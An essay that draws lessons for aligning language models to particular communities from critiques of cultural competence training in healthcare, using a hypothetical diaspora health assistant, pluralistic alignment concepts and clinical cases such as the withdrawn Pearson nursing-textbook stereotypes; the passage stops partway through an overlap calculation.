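# Aligning AI to Particular Communities: Lessons from the Critique of Cultural Competence Training in Healthcare

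## Cultural competence training, its critics, and alignment to communities

Cultural competence training teaches doctors, nurses, therapists and social workers to work well with people whose culture differs from their own. It developed in the United States in the 1980s and spread through professional schools, accreditation rules and, in a few states, licensing law. Critics inside and outside medicine have since argued that it can have the opposite effect by teaching staff to stereotype patients.

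Developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have recently taken up a task similar to cultural competence training. People all over the world ask these models questions, and they disagree about what a good answer is. Some researchers therefore work on community-specific alignment, which means shaping a model's behaviour to fit the values or norms of one particular group, such as a congregation, a profession or a diaspora. They must decide who belongs to the group, who may describe it, and how to tell whether its members are better served. Health services have argued over the same decisions for some forty years.

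### How the training arose and spread

The founding text of cultural competence, *Towards a Culturally Competent System of Care* (Cross, Bazron and colleagues, 1989), was about children's mental health and presented evidence that American services treated children differently by race. Black adolescents with serious emotional disturbances tended to end up in the juvenile justice system while white adolescents went into treatment, and services often assessed Hispanic children in a language other than their own. The monograph proposed "cultural competence" as the remedy, meaning behaviours, attitudes and policies that fit together and let an agency or its staff work effectively across cultures. The phrase may be older, since *Cultural models within general practice/family medicine training* reports that the nursing theorist Madeleine Leininger claimed to have used it first in the 1960s.

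Cross and colleagues set out a scale of six positions, from cultural destructiveness to cultural proficiency. Cultural blindness, which means treating everyone as if culture made no difference, is third from the bottom, well short of competence. Much of their programme concerned institutions. They wanted minority members on boards and planning committees, staff who reflected the clientele, and services that adapted to the client.

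Later practice narrowed the idea by applying it through training, which works on individuals. By 2002, the monograph had supplied the framework for numerous training efforts, according to Focal Point's *Reflecting on Cultural Competence*. *Why cultural safety rather than cultural competency is required* (Curtis, Jones and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the definitions in use internationally. A follow-up, *Refining the definitions of cultural safety, cultural competency and Indigenous health*, reported that the definitions in that review usually equated cultural competency with an individual professional's cultural knowledge and left out the organisation.

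Most courses follow a three-part plan. *Training in Cultural Competence for Mental Health Care* (Raval, Gopal and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known version, which requires awareness of how one's own culture shapes one's assumptions, knowledge of the families, beliefs and political history of different groups, and skill in adapting care. Other lists have "attitudes" instead of "awareness". The items can be very specific. Cross and colleagues reprinted a 1982 inventory of six personal attributes, eight areas of knowledge and ten skills, including the ability to distinguish stress arising within the person from stress arising from the social structure.

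Researchers have documented what courses teach in practice, at least in mental health. Chu and colleagues reviewed 37 trainings for mental health providers in 2022, and *EPA guidance on cultural competence training* (Schouler-Ocak, Zielke and colleagues, 2026), the European Psychiatric Association's review of the field, reports their counts.

| Aspect of the training | Item | Share of the 37 trainings |
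|---|---|---|
| Dimension of culture | Race or ethnicity | 64.9% |
| | Sexual orientation | 45.9% |
| | General multicultural identity | 43.2% |
| | Religion | 16.2% |
| | Immigration status | 13.5% |
| | Socioeconomic status | 13.5% |
| Subject matter | Information on sociocultural background | 89.2% |
| | Identity | 78.4% |
| | Discrimination and prejudice | 54.1% |
| Teaching method | Lectures | 89.2% |
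| | Discussions | 86.5% |
| | Assignments and exercises | 59.5% |
| | Clinical experience | 16.2% |
| | Modelling (demonstration) | 13.5% |
| Outcome assessed | Attitudes | 89.2% |
| | Knowledge | 81.1% |
| | Skills | 67.6% |

The typical course consists of lectures and discussion about people's backgrounds, most often their race or ethnicity. About one in six courses gave trainees clinical experience. All three outcomes in the count describe the trainee.

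The emphasis on race reflects where the idea developed. Raval and colleagues surveyed 800 students, teachers and practitioners in India and the United States, and note that in India the main markers of difference are religion, language group, class and whether someone lives in a town or a village. A syllabus written for one country therefore covers the wrong differences when it is used in the other.

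Cross and colleagues wrote that most professionals were unlikely to respond to calls for training unless licensing standards required competence. Sixteen years later, the New Jersey Legislature's *An Act concerning medical education* made training compulsory. The act, which became law in March 2005, requires every medical school in the state to teach cultural competency and students to complete the instruction to receive a diploma. Doctors who were already licensed but had not received such instruction had three years to document a course, or they could not renew their licences. The act cites a study in which physicians were far less likely to refer Black patients and women for cardiac catheterisation than white men with identical chest pain, but it cites no evidence that a course changes referrals.

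Adams (2005), in *Cultural competency now law in New Jersey*, reported that legislators and medical leaders believed the state was the first to tie licences to cultural competence training by law, and that some doctors thought a mandate was the wrong approach. California and New Mexico also tied licences to training, according to KFF Health News' *Some States Enacting Laws To Ensure Culturally Competent Care*. The American Psychological Association lists individual and cultural diversity among the competencies its accredited programmes must cover. The federal Office of Minority Health published national standards for culturally and linguistically appropriate services in 2000, and there are now 15. As of June 2023, no federal law or regulation required their use nationwide, as Network for Public Health Law's *National Standards for Culturally and Linguistically Appropriate Services* (2023)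 notes, so practice varies by state.

Official advice in the United Kingdom recommends culturally sensitive care universally, but Schouler-Ocak and colleagues cite a survey in which only 19 per cent of psychiatry trainees there had received appropriate training.

A community that relies on an accreditation rule for decent service can also lose that rule for reasons unrelated to whether the required training worked. The Liaison Committee on Medical Education (LCME), which accredits American medical schools, dropped its element on diversity programmes and partnerships in May 2025, citing conflict with state laws (LCME, 2025). HealthDay's *Medical schools no longer required to teach health inequities* (2026) reports that the committee has also removed language urging schools to teach about health inequities from its standards for the 2027-28 academic year. Earlier standards had named cultural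 competence and structural competence; an article in The Fulcrum describes what remains as a vague mention.

### The criticisms and the successors

Critics make three complaints about cultural competence training. Raval and colleagues summarise anthropologists' objection that the training essentialises cultures, treating each one as static and its members as all alike. Other critics ask what standing course designers have to describe a group. Cross and colleagues complained as early as 1989 that professional schools had failed to consult minority communities about the curriculum. The third complaint is that researchers often measure clinicians' confidence or comfort, which, as Schouler-Ocak and colleagues point out, may be unrelated to how respectful or effective the care is.

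Three newer ideas respond to these complaints. Cultural humility, proposed in 1998, is a commitment to examining one's own assumptions and learning from the patient rather than mastering facts about groups. Cultural safety, which began with a Māori nurse in New Zealand, is a standard that leaves patients to judge whether their care respected their identity. Structural competency is the ability to see how money, work, law and institutions produce problems that look cultural.

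The newer approaches have not replaced cultural competence. *Three zones of cultural competency* finds that "cultural competence" is still the dominant term in the health sciences. Schouler-Ocak and colleagues advise teaching humility and structural competence alongside it, and they use "cultural competence" as the name for the combined training. Much of the dispute is therefore about what the training should contain, and a course called "cultural competence" in 2026 may include much that its critics asked for.

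### How developers align a language model

A hypothetical diaspora association in a large city has 20,000 members, whose families came from the same region abroad over three generations. They differ in age, religion and schooling, and in which of two languages they read more easily. Many people of the same origin in the city have never joined. Members complain that ordinary chatbots give health advice that does not suit them, so the association pays a developer to build a health information assistant. It will explain conditions and treatments and tell people where to find care, but it will not diagnose.

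The developer starts from a model that a company has already trained on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. This training gives the model fluency and wide knowledge, but no dependable way of treating a person who asks a question. Alignment is the further work of making the model's behaviour fit what people want or value. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys the main methods, which the developer could use singly or together.

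Preference data are records of which of several answers people chose. In the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare answers to the same question, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher on the reward model. A more recent method, direct preference optimisation, omits the reward model and adjusts the language model directly, raising the probability of the answers people preferred relative to those they rejected. To use preference data, the association would need to find members willing to compare a great many answers about health.

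Using written principles requires fewer people. Under Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, people write down what a good answer should respect, and an AI model scores answers against that text. These scores replace human choices in training. The association could write such a document in committee. The results would then depend on the document's wording and on how the scoring model applies it when two principles conflict.

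Prompting takes even fewer resources. The developer adds instructions to the start of every conversation without changing the model's internal settings. The instructions may state a policy, supply passages from the association's own leaflets, or describe the user. Demographic conditioning means giving a model the user's age, origin, religion or similar labels so that it adapts its answers. Ziems and colleagues warn that such descriptions can lead a model to produce stereotypes or caricatures.

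Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) observe in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that preference training assumes a model should fit the "average" human preference, and so treats variation among people as noise. This matters for any minority. If 70 of every 100 raters prefer one answer, the reward model learns to score it higher, and training pushes the language model towards giving it to everybody, including people who side with the other 30.

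### Three kinds of pluralism, and whose views count

Pluralistic alignment is the broader aim of building models that serve people with different values. Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three meanings of the term, and most later work uses their distinctions.

A question from the invented case shows how much they differ. A member's 84-year-old mother has cancer that has returned, and the member asks the assistant whether to tell her. Suppose half of the members would tell the mother plainly, 30 per cent would first ask how much she wants to know, and 20 per cent would let the family decide together.

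An assistant with *Overton pluralism* sets out all three courses, with the reasons for each. The name comes from the "Overton window" of political science, the range of positions that a public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. If a question has a verifiable answer, such as the maximum daily dose of a painkiller, the assistant gives only that answer. Deciding how wide the window should be is difficult, because too wide a window gives false balance to a poor option, while letting experts set it by vote means that their own views determine what members get to read.

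With *steerable pluralism*, the assistant consistently answers from a stated perspective. If the association's policy is to ask the patient first, the daughter receives advice that follows from that policy. Formally, the model receives a question x and an attribute a, and its response must faithfully reflect a. This is the most natural interpretation of what an organisation wants when it commissions an assistant, and *Whose Alignment?* (2026) also classes alignment to one organisation's policy as steerable pluralism. In one domain of the paper's experiments, models reached similar accuracy in their outputs despite differing widely in how well they followed an organisation's decision process, so checking the answers alone would not have shown which values a model was applying. Sorensen and colleagues see a further danger when the attribute is broad. Steering by "member of this diaspora" may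 obscure differences among the people the label covers, whereas steering by a written policy on bad news would not.

*Distributional pluralism* asks for answers in proportion to a population. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the condition as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g),

where the left side is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x for group g, and the right side is the share of people in the group who give it. Asked the daughter's question a thousand times, the assistant would recommend plain speaking about 500 times, asking first about 300 times and a family decision about 200 times. That is useful for simulating a survey or piloting a questionnaire. As advice it is a lottery, and the daughter has no reason to want her answer drawn at random from her neighbours' opinions. The idea earns its place in the association's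 project as a check on whether the developer has understood how members differ.

It can mislead even as a check. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical example with two subgroups of equal size, in which 80 per cent of one and 20 per cent of the other prefer option A, so the population splits evenly. A model that reverses these percentages still reproduces the even split. If the subgroups were the association's older and younger members, the assistant would pass the test for the association as a whole but be badly wrong about both groups.

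For this reason Wu and Bodhwani insist on also asking whose preferences define success, and they distinguish whole populations, countries or regions, and subgroups. They collected 70 works up to October 2026 and could classify 29 of them by both kind of pluralism and type of population. Work on steerable and distributional pluralism for countries and subgroups was common, but none of the 29 covered Overton pluralism within a country or subgroup. Their search rules were strict, so the collection is not exhaustive, but it suggests that researchers have spent more effort on making models represent a group than on showing the range of reasonable views within one.

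Community-level alignment lies between two more familiar policies. Most deployed models follow one standard for all users, which is close to what Cross and colleagues called cultural blindness. Personalisation fits the model to a single person. In *CommunityBench*, Lin and Wei (2026) argue for the community as a middle ground, because a universal standard sidelines minority norms, while tailoring to each individual takes a lot of resources and has to rely on scanty data. They built a test from 6,919 communities on the discussion site Reddit and tried 17 models. Given four options on average, the best model picked the answer a community preferred 40 per cent of the time. Stronger models have since appeared, so that figure is a poor guide to what is possible now. The result more relevant to a diaspora association is that accuracy fell as communities got smaller, which Lin and Wei connect with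 the amount of data available about them.

Lin and Wei's case for the middle ground assumes that members of a community largely share values, but their own data cast some doubt on this. The average entropy of preferences, which measures how evenly opinion is spread over the options, was 1.54. Four equally popular options would score 2 on the usual scale. Lin and Wei chose the options for contrast and estimated the shares from votes, which may exaggerate the spread, but opinion within these communities still appears divided.

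Researchers also disagree about where personalisation belongs. Ziems and colleagues count it as steerable pluralism in which the perspective is a single user's. Wu and Bodhwani treat it separately because, they argue, predicting one person's preferences does not show that a system represents disagreement in a population. Separating the two is safer for the association, because an assistant could please each user who writes to it and still give the board no evidence that it serves the members, most of whom may never write to it.

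### Clinicians and models

Healthcare is a useful comparison because both it and AI alignment use descriptions of groups to decide how to treat individuals, which is risky. Schouler-Ocak and colleagues describe clinical staff who learn something true of one patient and apply it to others they assume share that patient's culture. Ziems and colleagues report that language models similarly tend to rely on stereotypes when researchers ask them to simulate demographic groups. Healthcare has had longer to try remedies, and has tried them on real patients and under law. But four differences between models and clinicians affect how far its lessons apply to AI.

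Cross and colleagues conceded that the average worker could not achieve comprehensive knowledge of so many varied groups, and advised learning what to ask and whom. Raval and colleagues give the same limit as one reason for cultural humility. The limit matters less for a model, whose training text covers more peoples than any clinician will meet, though it covers small communities thinly. The other reason for humility is that knowing what is common in a group does not tell anyone what a particular patient wants, and this applies fully to a model. A large store of facts may even increase the risk of stereotyping, since a model can produce a confident generalisation about almost any group from a single word in a question.

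Clinicians also make mistakes independently. One doctor may misjudge a family when another would not, and a patient can ask for a second opinion. A single model repeats the same error in every conversation where the question comes up, which can mean millions of conversations for a popular system. Sorensen and colleagues cite research showing that unfairness increases when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. However, a model's errors are simpler to correct. New Jersey had to allow three years for its doctors to each take a course, whereas a developer who finds the fault can correct it for all users at once.

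An assistant also has less information than a doctor about who is asking. A doctor has a record, can see the patient, and can usually follow up at another appointment, while the assistant has only what the user types. The daughter in the example might be a member of the association, a neighbour of different origin who heard about the service, or a nurse looking for help with a patient. The developer can have the assistant ask, or have it guess from a name or a turn of phrase, but guessing reintroduces the stereotype.

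Finally, the goal of alignment is less settled than that of healthcare. Clinicians and patients disagree about treatment, but they mostly agree that less pain and longer life are good, and they can measure both. Alignment has no such common measure, and even one user's wishes may conflict. Ziems and colleagues give the example of a learner who keeps requesting direct answers when hints would teach more, so the requests work against what the learner wants to achieve. For the association's assistant, there is an agreed test of whether it states a drug dose correctly, but none of whether the daughter is better served by three options or by the association's own advice, and the members themselves may disagree about that.

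## Checking whether the problem is one of values

Before the developer collects anyone's values, the diaspora association has to find out what is wrong with the chatbot advice its members complain about. The chatbot may recommend choices that members reject on principle. It may also write one of their languages badly, or send them to a clinic that closes before their shift ends. Clinicians have mistaken practical problems like these for cultural ones.

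### The missed HIV appointments

*Anthropology in the Clinic* (Kleinman and Benson, 2006) describes a Mexican man in California who had HIV and whose wife had died of AIDS a year earlier. His four-year-old son was also HIV positive, and the father was not bringing him in regularly for care. The clinicians assumed that he had a radically different cultural understanding of the illness, and a paediatrician consulted a medical anthropologist. The anthropologist found that the father understood HIV and its treatment almost completely, largely thanks to a local organisation that supported Mexican-American patients. He drove a bus for very low pay, often on late-night shifts, and had no time to bring the boy in as often as the doctors wanted.

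Lessons in Mexican health beliefs would not have helped these clinicians. They would have kept explaining HIV, however tactfully, to a man who already understood it, and the appointments would still have clashed with his work. Kleinman and Benson think the interview they recommend, which includes questions about work and money, would have prevented the misunderstanding.

### Structural competency

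In *Structural competency*, the psychiatrists Metzl and Hansen (2014) proposed that medical schools train students to look for causes like the father's shifts. Their definition covers many of the things a clinic records as symptoms, attitudes or diseases, not just problems that look cultural. These can also result from decisions made elsewhere about healthcare, food supply, zoning or transport, and even about what counts as an illness.

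Metzl and Hansen illustrate their approach with a typical teaching case. Mrs Jones, a Black woman in her sixties, arrives late for an appointment and will not take her blood pressure medication as prescribed. A conventional cultural competence course would have students ask about her background and her attitude to medicines. Metzl and Hansen keep those questions, but also ask how much time insurers and hospital rules allow the doctor to spend with her, whether she gets a branded drug or a generic, what policies affect the price, and where her nearest bus stop is.

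Asking such questions is one of five skills in their programme. Students also learn concepts from sociology, anthropology and urban planning, practise restating apparently cultural problems in structural terms, and study or design remedies. The last skill is humility about how much of this a doctor can understand or fix. In one of their examples of a remedy, medical students in Tennessee noticed that poor and minority patients were not taking their medicines after meals as instructed. The patients lived more than two hours' travel from a grocery store, so the students started a business that sent refrigerated food trucks to their neighbourhoods.

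Metzl and Hansen thought that attention to culture could hide such causes. They cited interviews with teachers at twenty American medical schools. Most of the teachers wanted to teach about health disparities, but the majority spoke of culture mainly as ethnic identity and did not examine the institutions or policies that might account for the disparities. Metzl and Hansen thought cultural competence courses encouraged this by teaching doctors to listen to individual patients' stories, when many of the causes lie outside the consulting room. A later training programme, *A Structural Competency Curriculum for Primary Care Providers*, gives the example of poorly controlled diabetes, which clinicians may attribute to a patient's reluctance to give up "culturally preferred" foods.

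In their 2014 paper, Metzl and Hansen propose structural training but report no trial of whether it improves care. Recognising a cause also does not give a doctor the means to remove it. In a survey they cite, 85 per cent of primary care doctors and paediatricians agreed that unmet social needs were making Americans less healthy, but the doctors were not confident that they could meet those needs.

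### When culture is the cause

Kleinman and Benson criticize cultural competence, but they accept that culture matters to diagnosis and care. They describe a graduate student from Beijing, whom they call Miss Lin, who developed palpitations, dizziness and headaches in the United States. A psychiatrist diagnosed a mixed depressive and anxiety disorder. Treatment helped, but she then dropped out and refused further contact. One of her cousins was in hospital with a chronic mental illness, and her family felt the stigma so strongly that she could not accept that she had a mental disorder herself. Questions about her income or her journey to the clinic would not have uncovered this problem. She pointed out that in China the term would be neurasthenia or a stress-related condition. The clinicians used that term instead and re-established contact.

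Participants in *What We Don't Speak of*, a study of Sweden's Finnish minority, described a similar failure. They said majority-Swedish staff had neglected symptoms that colleagues with a Finnish background took seriously, and had told older relatives to stop whining, mentioning that they were Finnish. These are patients' and relatives' accounts, and the staff might have described the events differently. If the accounts are right, a stereotype of the stoic Finn did harm that better knowledge of how Finns express distress would have prevented.

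Metzl and Hansen do not want to replace culture with structure either, so the two sides agree that a clinician should consider both. A problem can have a cultural cause without being a conflict of values, and this distinction matters for AI. Miss Lin and her clinicians may have wanted the same thing, and a change of vocabulary was enough to bring her back.

### An order for checking a model

The association's developer can apply this reasoning by checking five possible causes in order: language quality, access and cost, factual coverage of local conditions, tone, and values. Values come last because the other faults can produce the same complaint. If a member says that the assistant does not understand people like her, its answer may have been garbled or may have offended her principles. The developer cannot tell which without first ruling out the simpler faults.

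*Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025), a survey of AI users in Kenya and Nigeria, shows how these causes mix. The title refers to the extra work people do to make a badly fitting system usable. The survey recruited 411 users through social media advertising and university and professional networks, and asked them to select their difficulties from a list. Of the 385 whose answers could be classified, 51.9 per cent had a "cultural and linguistic" difficulty, 43.1 per cent had trouble with connections or speed, 33.8 per cent doubted the reliability of answers, and 14.0 per cent struggled with prompting or with being understood.

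The most common complaint in the largest category was that the system misunderstood the user's accent or language, although the category might seem to show a conflict of values. The table sorts the individual complaints by the five causes.

| Possible cause | How the association could test for it | Matching complaints (share of 385 users) |
|---|---|---|
| Language quality | Bilingual members compare answers to one question in both languages | Misunderstands accent or language (29.0%) |
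| Access and cost | Members use the service on their own phones and try to follow the advice | Needs a stronger signal (29.2%); slow answers (16.3%) |
| Local facts | Staff at nearby clinics check services, prices and rules | No sources or reasoning shown (19.0%); wrong answers (9.2%); misinformation (8.8%) |
| Tone | Members compare differently worded versions of the same advice | Judgement or bias in tone (8.5%) |
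| Values | Members explain why they reject an answer that has passed the other tests | None directly; "lacks cultural awareness" (21.2%) could mean values, tone or facts |

Nearly all the respondents were under 35 and most had been to university, so people with weaker English or worse connections probably have more trouble than these figures suggest. About a third had difficulties in more than one of the four categories, so the developer should finish the check even after finding a fault early.

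Language quality still varies a great deal between models. *HealMed* (2026) tested 14 models on medical questions in nine languages. Proprietary models were the most accurate and the most consistent across languages. The best non-proprietary model, Qwen3-32B-thinking, was 21.7 percentage points less accurate in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the six languages with more training data. *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026) found that the language of a question can also affect the quality of a model's clinical reasoning, although one reasoning model, OpenAI's o3, showed no overall gap. The association may be able to solve a language problem just by switching models.

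However, standard tests can miss dialect and everyday vocabulary. For *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts*, Dennison, Jain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 developers and subject experts behind eight AI services across seven countries. One service, a veterinary chatbot for Indian farmers, did not recognise several Tamil dialect words for "fever". Its developers added words to the instructions until there were too many, and then asked farmers to write in standard Tamil. The chatbot also returned treatments for goats when farmers asked about lambs, because the two Tamil words are similar. A farmer who received that advice might well conclude that the designers knew nothing about rural life.

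Access and cost determine whether people can use the assistant and follow its advice. *Teacher Professional Development on WhatsApp and LLMs* (2026) reports that teachers in Cameroon found a training chatbot on WhatsApp easy to adopt, but that poor connections and data limits frequently interrupted them. Dennison and colleagues describe a service for mothers in Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria that avoids this problem by using text messages, which work on basic phones and need no mobile data.

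The cost of following health advice came up repeatedly in Latin America. Peters, Espinoza and colleagues (2025), in *Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world*, held eight workshops in May and June 2024 with 108 people in Peru, Argentina and Latin American communities in Britain. The participants, who included health and computing professionals as well as members of the public, made up stories about health conversations from simple drawings, then talked to a chatbot that played a character from their story. The chatbot used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now outdated. When the researchers coded the transcripts by theme, money was the most prominent barrier to care, followed by distance and then by shortages of medicines, doctors or appointments. All the participants spoke Spanish and could spare a day to attend, so people in the most remote places were probably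 missing.

Peters and colleagues imagine a chatbot that recommends an electric air filter to someone with asthma whose windows have no glass and whose power often fails. The user would find the recommendation culturally inappropriate, although the cause is geographic or economic. Peters and colleagues therefore want designers to consider culture together with the economy, transport and family life, which counts against an ordered check. Their view describes the user's experience well, but the developer still has to know what to fix, because training the model on the community's values would not give it information about the power cuts.

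Missing local facts can be as misleading as missing dialect words. Dennison and colleagues describe a chatbot for Indian health workers that could not answer questions about a new state payment to families with a baby girl, because the scheme was not in its knowledge base. Staff noticed the gap in the chat logs and added the scheme. A lesson-planning tool for Indian teachers suggested Caesar salad when teachers needed a familiar dish to illustrate vitamins, so its developers instructed it to use Indian examples.

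A model that is fluent in a language may still lack local knowledge. *WorldBench* (2026) examined 400 failed attempts by AI agents at tasks in several languages. In 6.8 per cent of the failures in English and 21.4 per cent of those in other languages, the agent understood the instructions but failed because it used the wrong country's conventions. In *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, lawyers complained of "Americanised" answers that left out decisive local material. *MSQA* (2026) reports that models often stay confident when they misidentify local practices. The association therefore needs people with local knowledge to check the answers.

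Tone is harder to separate from values, because an answer can seem disrespectful on account of either one. To tell which is responsible, the developer can vary the wording while keeping the recommendation the same. If members accept the advice in one version and reject it in another, as Miss Lin did with her diagnosis, the wording is at fault. If they object to every version, the developer should look at what the answer recommends.

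The association can run all five tests with the same members in the same sessions, so checking values last does not mean postponing them. Some researchers would consider culture earlier. *AI-Powered Mental Health Chatbots in Africa* (2026), a systematic review, calls cultural adaptation a prerequisite for effectiveness and warns that users quickly abandon chatbots that developers have merely translated. This is a fair warning against stopping at translation. One of the review's examples is a Thai chatbot for older people that drew on Buddhist principles and traditional idioms and gained users' trust. But the developers changed the idioms and the religious content together, so the example cannot show which of them users responded to.

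### Evidence that values are the cause

In one small study, some of the complaints about ChatGPT only look like conflicts of values, but one probably is a real conflict. For *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)*, Jeon, Bunyi and colleagues (2026) ran a two-day workshop on the American West Coast with 13 people aged 18 to 24 who identified as Asian, Black or Hispanic. Participants had two 15-minute conversations with ChatGPT on mental health topics, reviewed them, and designed features they would prefer. The researchers then looked for themes in the discussions, reviews and chat logs. The conversations were temporary chats, in which ChatGPT had little information about the participants, and this may explain some of the generic advice it gave.

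One participant, an Asian international student, told ChatGPT that she was burned out and felt obliged to succeed because of her parents' sacrifices. It advised self-care. She objected that this presented mental health as "an individual problem" and ignored the family and cultural pressures that made it hard to discuss. Clinicians in the HIV case made the opposite mistake, seeing only culture and missing a man's working hours. Another participant said that ChatGPT's suggestion to confide in a friend assumed a culture where people talk easily about mental health. In both conversations ChatGPT lacked information about the user's circumstances, and the participants proposed that it ask for it.

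A third participant and her partner wrote to ChatGPT as a Hispanic high school student in conflict with a white friend who supported anti-immigration policies. ChatGPT advised that it was fine to stay quiet and that politics should not divide friends unless one of them behaves badly. The participant disagreed because she thinks political views can reveal a person's true character. She understood the advice, could have followed it, and did not dispute any fact. She also found the answer cold, but a warmer version would not have resolved her disagreement.

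Her case suggests that the association should look for members who read the language fluently, know the medical facts and could afford to follow the advice, but still reject it for a reason they can state. They would be the strongest evidence that the problem is one of values. Such members are likely to exist, since researchers have found that models' answers reflect a narrow range of values.

The reason a member gives for objecting to an answer may not be the real one. Health professionals in the Latin American workshops said that patients sometimes hide the truth out of embarrassment, and a member who cannot pay for a treatment may prefer to say that she disapproves of it. The developer can test the reason by changing the answer. If members still object after the developer has corrected the language, facts and tone, but stop objecting when only the recommendation changes, values are the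 likely cause. The developer can also show the answer to people outside the community. If they reject it just as often and for the same reason, the model has a general fault, and aligning it to this community in particular would be the wrong remedy.

Suppose the assistant tells the daughter from the earlier example to give her mother the cancer diagnosis plainly. A member who works as a nurse reads the answer in both languages, finds no medical error and thinks it is kindly worded, but objects that the family should decide together. The nurse's objection is about values, but it does not yet show that the assistant's values differ from the community's, because half of the association's members would give the same advice.

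## Deciding who counts as the community

Members of the diaspora association disagree about bad news. The nurse thinks families should decide together, while other members would tell the patient plainly. Before aligning the assistant to "the community", the developer has to decide who belongs to it and find out whether they agree. Designers of cultural competence courses often assumed agreement, picking a group by its ethnic label and listing what its members believe.

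### How a group becomes a trait list

Kleinman and Benson describe how clinical teaching leads to essentialism, which means treating all members of a group as if they shared fixed traits. People in medicine often use "culture" to mean ethnicity, nationality or language. Teachers then assume that patients of one ethnicity share a core set of beliefs about illness, as in the idea of "the Mexican patient". The course becomes a list of dos and don'ts for each background, which clinicians apply to each patient from that group.

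Each step loses information. Equating culture with ethnicity hides other differences between people, which Kleinman and Benson say include age, gender, class, religion, politics and personality. Treating the traits as fixed ignores change, a serious mistake with migrants. *Exploring the implicit meanings of 'cultural diversity'* (Zanting, Frambach and colleagues, 2024) cites research by Van Dijk, who found that care providers pictured migrants' culture as a copy of village life in the home country. Applying the list to a patient assumes that the patient shares the traits common in the group. Kleinman and Benson dispute the slogan that Chinese people eat pork and Jews do not. Millions of Chinese are vegetarians or Muslims, and one of the two authors is a Jew who loves pork.

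A developer can make the last mistake without making the other two. A finding that 60 per cent of a group's members prefer family decision-making may accurately describe the group, but it becomes a stereotype when an assistant assumes that the next member shares that preference.

Zanting and colleagues looked for the assumption of fixed traits in 52 articles on cultural diversity that medical education journals published between 2015 and 2022. They found four ideas of culture. In the first, culture is a fixed characteristic of the patient. This idea appeared mainly in work on cultural competence and cultural safety, although critics had offered cultural safety as a remedy. The second adds class, gender, sexuality and other identities, but still as fixed labels. In the third, culture emerges between people, and in the fourth, it is a product of power.

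Developers also try to make demographic conditioning more precise by adding labels. "A 34-year-old Muslim nurse from the region" describes fewer people than "a person from the region", but a model can stereotype the smaller group just as easily.

Shepherd (2019), in *Cultural awareness workshops*, suggests that trait lists persist because there would be little reason to hold a workshop about a group without obvious differences to teach. Workshops therefore tend to focus on exotic and traditional customs, giving trainees a quick tour that critics call the "museum approach". Alignment projects have a similar incentive. A dataset about a community whose members answer like everybody else is hard to publish or sell, so developers are likely to choose questions on which groups differ.

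Shepherd also describes a clinical danger called "cultural overshadowing". A clinician who expects unusual behaviour from people of a certain background may attribute a patient's symptoms to culture and miss a mental illness that needs treatment. The article is a commentary that draws on published research and on Shepherd's experience of developing cultural competence courses and attending more than a dozen. It explains how the error can happen but does not measure how often it does.

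### The Pearson textbook

In October 2017 the publisher Pearson withdrew a section called "Cultural Differences in Response to Pain" from *Nursing: A Concept-Based Approach to Learning*, a textbook for student nurses. The page began with an instruction to nurses to approach each client "with cultural competence", according to *People Are Freaking Out Over 'Racist' Theories In Nursing Textbook* (2017). It then listed traits for "Arabs/Muslims", "Asians", "Blacks", "Jews", "Hispanics" and "Native Americans".

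JTA's *Publisher apologizes for nursing textbook that stereotypes Jews and others* quotes several of the textbook's stereotypes. The textbook said that Jews were often "vocal and demanding of assistance" and that Black patients often reported higher pain intensity. It also said that Chinese patients might go without painkillers to avoid distracting the nurse from more pressing work, a line Harper's reprinted in *Regarding the Pain of Others* (2018).

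A nurse who believed these entries would have a reason to discount one patient's complaints and to expect another to stay silent, and either could get too little pain relief. Many of the lines included the word "may", but this did little to prevent such mistakes, because the page didn't indicate how many patients each line fitted or how to recognise them.

Mic's *Pearson issues apology for publishing racist theories about treating pain* reports that the protest began on a Monday with a Facebook post by a user named Onyx Moore, and that Pearson apologised that Thursday. Moore objected that the page lumped together peoples with very different beliefs and left out countless others. The headings also overlapped, so a nurse with a Black Jewish patient would have found two sets of instructions. Pearson removed the material from current and future editions, promised to recall printed copies, and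 began checking its other nursing titles. Its spokesman maintained that cultural differences in attitudes to pain were an important topic, but said Pearson had presented them inappropriately.

Moore could photograph the page and Pearson could delete it because the generalisations were written as a list. A language model may contain the same generalisations, but nobody has listed them and they appear only when a question prompts them, so a developer has to look for them.

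### What knowledge of a group is good for

Pearson's spokesman had a point, since some generalisations about groups are accurate and help patients. Miss Lin's clinicians needed to know how strong the stigma of mental illness could be in a Chinese family, though Kleinman and Benson add that many Chinese people now accept a diagnosis of depression.

Sickle cell anaemia is a better test because there are figures for it. *Racial Categories in Medical Practice* (Braun, Fausto-Sterling and colleagues, 2007) examines its reputation in the United States as a disease of Black people. The gene change behind it is common in sub-Saharan Africa, where between 10 and 40 per cent of people carry it. But the rates differ widely even within a country as small as The Gambia: 4 per cent among the Mandinka, 14 per cent among the Wolof and just under 30 per cent among the Fula. An American clinic would probably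 record all three as "Black or African American". Two peoples in India have rates of 33 and 35 per cent, and a clinician who relied on the usual label would not think of testing them. Braun and colleagues advise doctors to start from symptoms and to ask where a patient's ancestors came from. Doctors who do this still use knowledge about groups, but the groups are smaller and the doctors use the knowledge to decide what to ask.

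A calculation shows why a true generalisation can be a poor guide to one person. Suppose the association measures how much say people think a family should have in medical decisions, and compares equal numbers of members and other residents of the city. Scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, and the members' average is half a standard deviation higher (the standard deviation is the usual measure of spread). With d for the gap between the averages in standard deviations, and Φ(z) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z,

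overlap = 2Φ(−d/2) = 2Φ(−0.25) ≈ 0.80

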